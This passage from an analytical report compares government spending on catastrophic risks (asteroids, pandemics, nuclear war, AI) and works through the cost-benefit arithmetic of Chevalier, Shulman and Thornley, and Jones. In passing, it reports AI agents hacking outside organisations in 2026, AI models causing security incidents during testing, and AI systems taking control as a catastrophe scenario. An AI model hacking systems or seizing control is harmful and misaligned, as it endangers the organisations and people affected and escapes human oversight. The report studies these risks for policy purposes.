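| Asteroid that could end civilisation | 1 in 700,000 | Up to everyone | About $300 million in the US and at most $193 million in Europe | Chevalier, 2025 |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | About 1 in 100 | Over 1.2 million in the US alone | $17.6 billion requested in the US (2023 Budget) | Shulman and Thornley, 2025 |
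| Engineered pandemic | About 1 in 1,000 | At least a tenth of humanity | Part of the line above | Shulman and Thornley, 2025 |
| Nuclear war between the US and Russia | About 1 in 260 | Billions, mostly from famine | Under $1 billion for proposed new measures; existing spending is hard to define | Shulman and Thornley, 2025 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | About 1 in 1,000 | Up to everyone | About $150 million in the US, UK and EU | Shulman and Thornley, 2025; DSIT, 2025; Associated Press, 2026; Transformer |

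The probability of nuclear war is a combined estimate from experts and superforecasters. Martin Hellman estimates the annual probability of a war starting from something like the Cuban Missile Crisis at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. The death toll depends on whether smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. One estimate is that the famine would kill 5.5 billion people. Shulman thinks such a nuclear winter is less likely, but still expects billions of deaths.

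Spending to prevent nuclear war is hard to define because governments say that their nuclear arsenals prevent war. If the arsenals count, this is by far the best-funded risk in the table. Otherwise, the total covers only diplomacy, inspections and safer command systems. Much of what Shulman and Thornley recommend, such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, requires political agreement more than money. A small budget is therefore weaker evidence of neglect for nuclear war than for asteroids.

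Asteroids and AI are easier to compare. If an impact by an asteroid of the size in the table would kill everyone, the expected loss is about 11,400 deaths a year, and the United States and Europe spend about $43,000 per expected death. On Ord's estimate, and again assuming that everyone dies, the expected loss from AI is 8 million deaths a year, and the budgets of the three AI bodies come to less than $20 per expected death. The two amounts would be equal if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were about 1 in 2.3 million.

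As with Lee's comparison with the military, this doesn't prove that the AI budget is too small, because spending another dollar on asteroids may achieve much more. Astronomers can find an asteroid years before it would hit, and NASA has already pushed one off course. Chevalier says the technology for removing the asteroid risk is much better and much more clearly defined than anything available for AI.

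### What asteroid spending implies about the value of a life

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but gave it little money for the search. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, when NASA got funding for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In 2022 the DART spacecraft changed the path of an asteroid that was big enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth.

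Chevalier asks what value of an American life would justify the amount the United States chose to spend. She works it out as follows.

1. An asteroid that could end civilisation has a chance of 1 in 700,000 a year, or 1.4 in a million. An asteroid that could destroy a city has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and a 2% chance of landing on the United States if it comes, which adds 1 in a million. Without any defence, the yearly risk to the country is therefore about 2.4 in a million.
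2. Her rough guess is that the American programme has halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000.
3. Multiplied by 340 million Americans, the reduction saves about 4,080 lives on average.
4. The programme cost $3 billion, which is a generous estimate. Dividing by 4,080 gives about $735,000 a life, which she rounds to $0.75 million.

Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million, ten times as much. At that value, the same reduction in risk would have been worth about $31 billion.

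Chevalier gives several reasons why the true figure could be higher than $0.75 million. The calculation assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money would buy twice the safety. DART may also have gone better than its planners expected, in which case they thought they were buying less safety for the money. Surveillance also has ongoing costs. She concludes that spending is probably still low by the usual standards.

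Her guess that the programme halved the risk matters more than any of these. If it removed only 5% of the risk, the implied value of a life would be about $7.4 million, almost exactly Jones's benchmark. One successful test on a small asteroid is weak evidence that the danger from large ones has halved, although the programme has also paid for finding and tracking them. She also counts an asteroid that hits one American city as killing all 340 million Americans. If it killed a million people, the implied value would rise to about $1.2 million. However, she counts only ten years of benefits from a reduction she describes as permanent, and counting more would lower the implied value. Some gap seems likely, but the factor of ten is uncertain.

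The gap is much wider if foreigners' lives count too. In a world of 8 billion people, halving the chance of a civilisation-ending impact for ten years saves about 57,000 lives on average, at roughly $53,000 per life.

### Pandemic preparedness before and after Covid-19

Pandemics are the most useful comparison for anyone who distrusts forecasts, since they have happened many times. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy, or around $5 trillion. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, which would be $8 billion to $16 billion worldwide. Even if we count only the economic loss and not the deaths, spending $16 billion a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about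 0.3 percentage points.

Covid-19 arrived within months of the 2019 report, but governments have still funded only a fraction of what it called for, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. It adds that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that governments never carried out most of the recommendations. The newsletter rejects the case for treating AI as an existential risk, so it has no stake in showing that governments spend too little on catastrophes, but it still concludes that they spend too little on pandemics and cyberattacks.

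Shulman and Thornley come at the same question from the benefit side. They start from an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly probability of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is then worth

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

A pandemic this bad has occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%, so they are asking for that risk to be cut by a fifth. They think their measures would easily achieve that. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, and a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater.

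But the costs Shulman and Thornley give for these measures add up to about $300 billion over ten years, or $30 billion a year. On this calculation, the measures break even only if they cut the yearly risk by about 0.19 percentage points, which is a thin margin. It would be wider with an up-to-date estimate of the damage, because the $16 trillion figure assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll has passed 1.2 million. The measures would also offer some protection against much worse pandemics, including engineered ones. The $1 to $2 per person in the 2019 report, about $340 million to $680 million a year for the United States, would pay for far more modest measures and is correspondingly easier to justify.

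AI has no equivalent of the once-a-century figure, so someone can accept all of this arithmetic about pandemics and still think the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible.

### Several catastrophes at once

The calculations so far treat each risk separately. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that this can give the wrong answer when a society faces several catastrophes, because averting one changes the value of averting the others. A government that assesses each project separately and approves every one whose benefits exceed its costs may approve too many.

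This example uses invented numbers and a simplified model of the kind they use. Suppose people would permanently give up at most 50% of their consumption to eliminate catastrophe A, and at most 20% to eliminate catastrophe B. Averting A costs 20% of consumption and averting B costs 15%, so each project is worth its cost when considered alone.

To judge the projects together, assume that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. This is a common assumption in economics. Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up to avert a catastrophe, and let

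K = w / (1 − w)

That gives K = 1 for A and K = 0.25 for B. In this model the values of K add up across catastrophes, although the values of w do not. The best plan is the one with the highest score, where

score = (1 + total K of the catastrophes averted) × (share of consumption left after paying)

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 |
| Avert B only | 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.06 |
| Avert A only | 2 × 0.80 = 1.60 |
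| Avert both | 2.25 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 1.53 |

The society should avert A and live with B. While A threatens to make everyone poorer, preventing a further loss is worth a lot. Once A is averted, people can expect a richer future, so the most they would pay to avert B drops from 20% of consumption to about 11%, less than the 15% that averting B costs.

This interaction makes almost no difference at present budgets. If people would pay 1% of consumption to avert one disaster and 0.5% to avert another, averting the first lowers what they would pay to avert the second only to 0.495%. The interaction starts to matter when a proposal would cost several percent of national income, as some proposals for AI would.

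For disasters that kill everyone, preventing one can instead make preventing another more valuable. If two independent threats each have a 10% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing one threat raises it to 90%, a gain of 9 percentage points, and removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of 10. Preventing extinction from AI is therefore worth slightly more in a world safe from engineered pandemics, because people are more likely to be alive to benefit.

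### Do people care little, or does politics fail?

Governments may spend little on asteroids and pandemics because people do not value protection from such disasters very highly, or because people do value it and the political system fails to deliver it. Chevalier leaves both possibilities open. She notes that some people may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, but also that the public may be unable to judge small probabilities well enough to demand the right amount of protection.

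Polling supports the view that low spending on asteroid defence is a political failure. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Respondents were not committing any money, and they may not know what NASA spends. But the programme costs each American only about 90 cents a year, and spending the full $31 billion over ten years would cost each about $9 a year. It is hard to believe that people who want asteroid defence at the top of the list would refuse to pay that much.

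The standard economic explanation for underspending is free-riding between countries. Protection from an asteroid covers everyone, whoever pays, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier finds some sign of this. Europe covers about as much of the Earth's surface as the United States and faces a similar risk, but it spends about half as much per person, even on a generous count, and other countries spend almost nothing. But Europeans are also poorer, and studies put a correspondingly lower value on their lives, so she judges that Europe and the United States underspend to a similar degree. Free-riding can't easily explain the American shortfall, because the $0.75 million includes only American lives. Even a government that cared nothing for foreigners and expected no help from them would have had reason to spend more.

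Free-riding could do more damage with AI than with asteroids, because AI brings large profits and strategic advantages. If rich countries pay for safety research, others can use the results without contributing. If the United States slows its AI development instead, poorer countries that need the income more may take greater risks and undo some of the reduction in danger.

*AI as Normal Technology* traces the failure to prepare for pandemics to voters, who reward politicians for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation before it. Successful prevention earns less gratitude than relief because people don't see the harm it averted. This pattern is costly if prevention is the better investment, as it usually seems to be. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a review of decades of studies in which measures against ordinary disasters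 returned a median of about $4 for every $1 spent.

Unfamiliar risks are at a further disadvantage because few people think about them unless asked. In Gallup polls, about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem, even though many say they are worried about AI when a pollster brings it up. The newsletter compares two events of 2026. When groups of AI agents hacked outside organisations during the summer, the hacks made only a few headlines. Coverage was far greater when a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned of human extinction, although his resignation did not change the danger. According to the newsletter, the hacks, which had harmed no ordinary people, looked like every other hack in the news.

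Andrew Leigh's lecture for the Australian Treasury gathers these explanations into a single account. He treats the probability of extinction as depending on two stocks: dangerous capability, which raises it, and defensive capacity, which lowers it. Effort to reduce risk can slow the growth of the first or build up the second. Either way, the benefit to society is greater than the benefit to whoever makes the effort, and Leigh names five forces that widen the gap:

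- Future people gain most from survival, but have no say in today's decisions.
- Every country benefits when one country reduces the risk, so each waits for the others.
- Companies and states earn more from building powerful technology than from making it safe, because safety also benefits their rivals.
- Officials have no long run of data on extinction, so they may underestimate the risk, and there may be dangers that nobody has thought of.
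- Politicians get little credit for a disaster that did not happen, and voters have little reason to study a problem they can't affect.

Leigh does not say in the lecture which forces matter most, but asteroids and pandemics offer some evidence. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk fairly well, and no industry profits from it. The shortfalls calculated by Chevalier and by Shulman and Thornley don't depend on future generations. The two remaining forces, free-riding and weak political rewards, therefore seem to be enough to cause underspending on their own. All five forces apply to AI. If governments underprepare for a disaster as familiar as a pandemic, it would be surprising for them to have set the right budget for AI.

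Recent British spending fits this account, because it followed visible trouble, as spending did after September 11. The extra £120 million came after several months in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security incidents during testing, and in the same week that governments were taking websites offline because AI had found serious flaws in the programming language PHP. But a careful government might have done the same, since the incidents were also new evidence about the risk.

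### Should the worst disasters get less?

All of this takes for granted that a disaster which could kill billions deserves more money than it gets. There is a statistical argument that it may not. In many kinds of disaster, deaths roughly follow a power law, which means that the chance of an event killing more than x people is proportional to

x^(−α)

where α is a constant that measures how quickly large events become rare. The probability of an event of exactly size x then falls in proportion to x^(−α−1). Multiplying by the x deaths it would cause gives an expected loss proportional to x^(−α), which shrinks as x grows.

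For wars, estimates of α range from about 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.6. If governments spent in proportion to expected deaths, a war 1,000 times as deadly as another would get 1,000^(−1.6) times as much money, or about one 63,000th. On this view, it is reasonable for governments to spend much less on the very worst events, because their rarity more than offsets their higher death tolls.

The logic is sound, but the 63,000 figure is misleading because it compares wars that kill between 1,000 and 1,001 people with wars that kill between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. No government plans for such narrow ranges. A more natural comparison is between wars that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people and those that kill 1 million to 10 million. The second range is 1,000 times as wide, so its expected deaths are lower by a factor of only 1,000^0.6, or about 63. The larger wars would still deserve less money. If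 α were below 1, expected deaths would rise from each tenfold range to the next.

The curve for past wars also probably does not extend to the largest possible ones, because nuclear weapons have made it possible for a single war to kill billions of people. The estimates in the table, a 1-in-260 chance each year and 5.5 billion deaths, imply about 21 million expected deaths a year, far more than wars have killed in any recent year. If those estimates are even roughly right, the largest wars account for most of the expected deaths, and a curve fitted to smaller wars would miss this.

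Spending in proportion to expected deaths also makes sense only if a dollar is equally effective against disasters of every size. Sometimes one measure works against disasters of many sizes. A new vaccine method, for example, helps in both ordinary and extreme pandemics, so there is no need to divide its cost between them.

The power-law argument shows that a small budget for the worst events is not by itself a sign of neglect. It can show little more than that for AI, because there is no series of past AI disasters from which to estimate α. Anyone who uses it to argue against spending on AI has to assume that the frequency of AI disasters will fall with size as it has for wars, which is as much a forecast as Ord's 10%.

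## The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley also start from Ord's 10%, but they use it to judge a particular policy. They combine it with his forecasts for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, design a ten-year package of measures against all three risks, and ask whether Americans would gain more from the package than it cost. They are not neutral. When they circulated the work as a 2024 working paper, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of AI safety research, and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. But they show their calculations, and readers can check them with a calculator.

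### The risk to one American

Over the next 100 years, Ord puts the risk at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war.

1. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. This treats the three risks as independent.
2. If every decade is equally dangerous, the risk per decade is the x for which (1 − x)^10 = 0.83. That gives about 1.85%.
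3. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, and the world should have fewer than 9 billion until 2035. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, an American's risk is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%.
4. About 6.45% of Americans will die of something else during the decade. Allowing for them leaves a risk of roughly 1%.

Shulman and Thornley say this is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident, but it is closer to eight times based on their figure of 41,000 road deaths a year.

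The three inputs don't measure the same thing. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics cover only existential catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley point out that this makes the total too low, because an engineered virus could kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects. Ord's 10% for AI may instead push the total too high, because it includes futures in which AI systems take control and leave most people alive. The nuclear figure assumes that every full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, although Shulman thinks the toll would probably be lower than the 5.5 billion estimate.

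None of this changes the value of the package, because the benefit depends only on how far the package lowers the risk, not on the 1% starting level. The starting level matters for judging whether a claimed reduction is believable.

### The package

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness in the 2023 US Budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| Network to monitor rivers and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
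| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. Besides the vaccines and protective equipment, they want safer laboratories, better ways to trace an engineered pathogen to its makers, and authority for the convention's staff to investigate suspected breaches. Their nuclear proposals include reviving the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles and keeping AI systems out of nuclear command. They concede that experts disagree about what such measures would achieve.

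The AI money would pay for research on making very powerful systems do what people intend, on understanding how neural networks work internally, and on the rules and institutions that AI development needs. Shulman and Thornley don't itemise the $10 billion, which is a rough upper limit. Spending $1 billion a year would be a big increase, at 100 times the current budget of the US government's centre for testing AI models.

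About 94% of the money goes to pandemic measures and about 3% to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, which they round down to 0.055 points, or about 1 in 1,800.
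2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At a VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives in ten years. Discounting at 7% a year means dividing by 1.07^10, or about 1.97, which leaves $646 billion.

So the package is worth about 1.6 times its cost. That cost comes to about $1,200 for each American.

In terms of the size of the risk, this is a reasonable use of the VSL. A reduction of 1 in 1,800 over a decade is about 1 in 18,000 a year, and economists often estimate the VSL from changes of around 1 in 10,000. This comparison doesn't show whether the VSL also suits the death of almost everyone at once.

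Steps 3 and 4 are cautious. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range. The 7% rate is the higher of the two official rates. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that all the benefit comes at the end of the tenth year.

They calculate that if a catastrophe would otherwise happen in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing it belong to people who were alive in 2025. Children born in between account for the rest. Eighty percent of the $646 billion benefit is $517 billion, which is more than the package costs, so the case for it doesn't depend on the value of future generations.

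Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 points rather than 0.1. They say this raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5, and their inputs give about 8. If they also use the $11.8 million VSL and a 3% discount rate, the ratio exceeds 20. The table includes some combinations they don't report.

| Reduction in risk (percentage points) | VSL | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit divided by $400 billion |
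|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $11.8 million | 3% | $161 billion | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

The value of a statistical life and the discount rate together change the answer by a factor of about 2.5. Switching between Shulman and Thornley's two guesses for the reduction in risk changes it by a factor of five, and a sceptic could easily choose a number ten times smaller than their lower guess.

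### The same sum in years of life

Health economists often count years of life instead of lives. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life-year, one year in full health, and American researchers frequently consider a treatment worth funding if it costs less than $50,000 per year gained. Shulman and Thornley object that this threshold dates from the mid-1990s and that nobody has raised it for inflation or growth. Adjusting it would put it above $100,000.

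Preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill every American would save about 14.6 billion American life-years, or roughly 44 per person. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth

0.001 × 5/9 × 14.6 billion × $100,000 / 1.07^10 ≈ $412 billion

That only just covers the rounded-up cost. At $50,000 the benefit halves to $206 billion and the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of its measures would still pass.

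The check discounts the ten years before the catastrophe but counts every later year of life in full, including years in the 2070s. This is generous, because health economists normally discount later years too. With a 3% discount rate throughout and 44 remaining years of life for everyone, the benefit is about $330 billion, which is close to the itemised cost of $319.6 billion and below $400 billion. On this measure, a 0.1-point reduction is borderline cost-effective.

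### One world in a thousand

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they don't have room for a full defence, and they offer a thought experiment instead. They consider an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ in whatever we are uncertain about. If the evidence supports a 55% chance that the Democrats will win the next presidential election, they win it in 55% of these worlds. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 world in 1,000.

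This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. We can use Ord's figures to see how much the package would have to achieve. If the risks are spread evenly over the century, roughly ten worlds in every 1,000 suffer an AI catastrophe this decade, five a nuclear war and three an engineered pandemic. Saving one of those 18 or so worlds seems a modest goal for $400 billion, and on the cautious inputs the package breaks even if it saves about one world in 1,600.

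A reduction of 0.1 points looks harder to achieve once you consider where the money goes. If it had to come entirely from the pandemic measures, they would need to prevent a third of all catastrophic engineered pandemics. The best guess of 0.5 points is harder still to defend, because engineered pandemics account for only 0.3 points of risk. On these figures, at least 0.2 points would have to come from the nuclear and AI measures, which get about 6% of the money. The risk from pandemics could be larger, since Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers. Even so, 0.1 points seems a much safer estimate than 0.5.

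One measure can also reduce the value of another, as Shulman and Thornley show with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe. The risk of existential catastrophe is therefore 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and the monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever came second would cut it by only 0.25, so it would cost twice as much per unit of risk reduced.

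A package can therefore pass the test even if some of its parts would fail on their own. If $10 billion of AI work prevented a tenth of AI catastrophes, that work alone would provide the whole 0.1 points, and the other $310 billion would need a separate justification. The pandemic measures may well have one, because they also protect against diseases like Covid-19.

Shulman and Thornley present their proposal as an extension of what US agencies already do. Presidents have required cost-benefit analysis of major regulations since the Reagan administration. But an official who doubts the 0.1-point figure has no data to check it against.

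### When the danger comes

Dividing the century's risk evenly between decades is unrealistic, especially for AI. Ord reaches his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 by a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. Most of that risk falls in whichever decades such systems arrive and spread. Someone who expects them after 2035 would put the risk this decade much lower than the 1% that an even spread implies, while someone who expects them in the next few years would put it higher.

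Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics could be more than a decade away. They think this is partly offset by the likelihood that people will be better prepared in later decades. They don't mention another offset, which is that research done now could still reduce a danger that arrives in the 2040s. A calculation that stops after ten years omits this benefit.

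### Whose losses count

The calculation counts only Americans. Reducing the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average, about 27 times the number of Americans saved. Leaving out foreigners is cautious, and there is precedent for including them, since the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions.

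A country with a fifth of America's population and half its VSL would gain a tenth as much from the same reduction in risk, or about $65 billion, so it could not justify buying the package alone. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost. On their cautious inputs, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive even for the United States, but a group of countries could find it worthwhile.

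They also leave out catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people, which the package would make less likely. They suggest that death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic may deserve a higher VSL than death in a traffic accident. EPA and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for cancer risks because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant.

On the other side, the $400 billion covers only government spending. If work on AI governance led to rules that delayed useful products, people would lose the benefits of those products in the meantime, and the calculation leaves out that loss. This omission is small for a research budget but large for a policy of slowing AI down.

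### The AI part on its own

Shulman and Thornley don't give a break-even figure for the AI measures, but one follows from their numbers. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of AI work repays its cost when it lowers the decade's risk by

0.1 × 10 / 646 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

That threshold is about 1 in 65,000, or 15 in a million. It is roughly seven times as high as the threshold of 2 in a million that results from valuing every American life at $14.2 million without discounting. The table uses the same method for the other measures, and its last column compares each threshold with Ord's estimate of the risk.

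| Hazard | Risk this decade, spread evenly | Cost of measures | Reduction needed to break even | Share of that hazard's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.05% | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 0.15% |
| Nuclear war | 0.51% | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 0.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.30% | $300 billion | 1 in 2,200 | 15% |

Other reasonable inputs don't change the AI threshold much. It is about 1 in 41,000 if each life-year is valued at $100,000, and about 1 in 160,000 with the $11.8 million VSL and the 3% discount rate. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone rather than five people in nine, the original figure becomes about 1 in 116,000.

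The AI spending could therefore still be justified if the risk were much lower than Ord estimates. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, about 1 in 10,000 this decade, the $10 billion would have to remove 15% of it to pass the cost-benefit test. That is a lot to expect of a research programme, but not absurd. If the risk were below 1 in 65,000, the spending would fail the test even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

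Someone who accepts anything close to Ord's figure can still reject the spending, but only if they think it would remove less than about 1/700 of the risk. This position is defensible, because public money could achieve almost nothing if nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, or if companies would do the useful research anyway. The calculation can't settle this, because the effect of the spending is one of its assumptions.

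Such a low threshold is also of little use for choosing between projects, because officials could convince themselves that almost any AI safety proposal lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000. Each further $10 billion would have to lower the risk by another 1 in 65,000, even though the most promising projects would already be funded.

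## How much of national income to spend on AI risk

While Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package of measures is worth its price, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) asks how large the whole budget should be. Jones concludes that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if it placed no value on future generations. His main results appear too high on his own assumptions, because his model mixes two units of income. The model is still useful because it shows clearly what the right budget depends on.

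### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones puts the mortality rate of Covid-19 at around 0.3%. People stayed at home, businesses closed, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, which Jones treats as money "spent" to reduce deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so he suggests that a comparable effort to reduce it could be worthwhile.

Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%.

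The comparison depends heavily on how briefly the loss lasted. If it is reasonable to spend 4% of one year's GDP to avoid a 0.3% risk, the same rate gives about 13% of one year's GDP for a 1% risk. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3% a year rather than 4%. The 0.3% is also the wrong figure to compare with the cost, because it measures the share of people who died, while the lost output was the cost of preventing other deaths.

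Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home during the Covid-19 pandemic protected themselves most, and that a government paying for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Spending to prevent extinction protects everyone, so the response to Covid-19 doesn't show that Americans would pay as much for it.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also objects that the deaths and the costs of the response were easy to identify in the pandemic, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of (Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*). He suggests climate change as another comparison and puts US spending on it at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP. But he notes that climate trends are more predictable and the catastrophes more concrete.

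### From the value of a life to a share of income

Jones has a better argument, which doesn't need the pandemic. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person

That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. People can be willing to pay more than a year's income because they are protecting all their remaining years. Jones says that spending 5% of GDP a year could be appropriate if the danger arrives within two decades.

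However, people would pay at most $100,000 to remove the whole 1% risk. If the spending removes only a tenth of it, they should pay at most $10,000. The model is meant to account for how much of the risk the spending removes.

It has a single typical person, who has income y and chooses how much of it, x, to spend on safety. The rest, c, goes on consumption. At the end of a period of several years there is one chance of extinction, δ(x), which falls as x rises. Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of their life. The person chooses x to maximise

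u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption during the period, V is the wellbeing from life afterward, and β is the discount factor on V. We can derive the best x in three steps.

1. One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the wellbeing that a dollar of consumption would have brought. It gains −δ′(x) · β · V, the fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. At the best x, the two are equal.
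2. Let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In symbols, η = −δ′(x) · x / δ(x).
3. Let s be the share of income spent on safety, so that x/c = s/(1 − s). Multiplying both sides of the first equation by x and dividing by u′(c) · c gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c) · c)

The right-hand side is the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life measured in units of consumption. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of average consumption.

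Jones then puts in values he considers low. He assumes that raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01%, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. With a 1% risk this gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In the first public version, from January 2025, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least this share of GDP. By March he had weakened that to "could be optimal". The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.01, which he supports only by saying that it seems plausible.

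### What the spending achieves

The short formula treats effectiveness as a fixed number, although it should change as spending grows. Jones therefore specifies how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αNx)

The first term is the risk that no amount of money can remove. The second is the removable risk, which falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar removes less than the last. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α sets how fast the risk falls. Jones derives α from a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

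| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of life | In years of consumption, before adjusting for age | 180 | 90 to 270 |
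| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also discounts future wellbeing at about 1% a year and makes the same assumption about the value of an extra dollar as in the earlier example of two catastrophes. He reduces the value of life because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left after a decade, so $10 million becomes $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption.

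Under the baseline assumptions, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%.

### The published results

Jones solves the model numerically and finds that the best budget under the baseline assumptions is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time.

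| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
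| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The budget falls if spending is either less or more effective at reducing risk than the baseline assumes. Less effective spending is harder to justify, and when spending is very effective, a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

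In the last row, Jones includes one future generation, the same size as today's population. He values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, because its members would be newborn and the average American is about 40.

The model can also recommend spending nothing. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

ξT × WTP < 1

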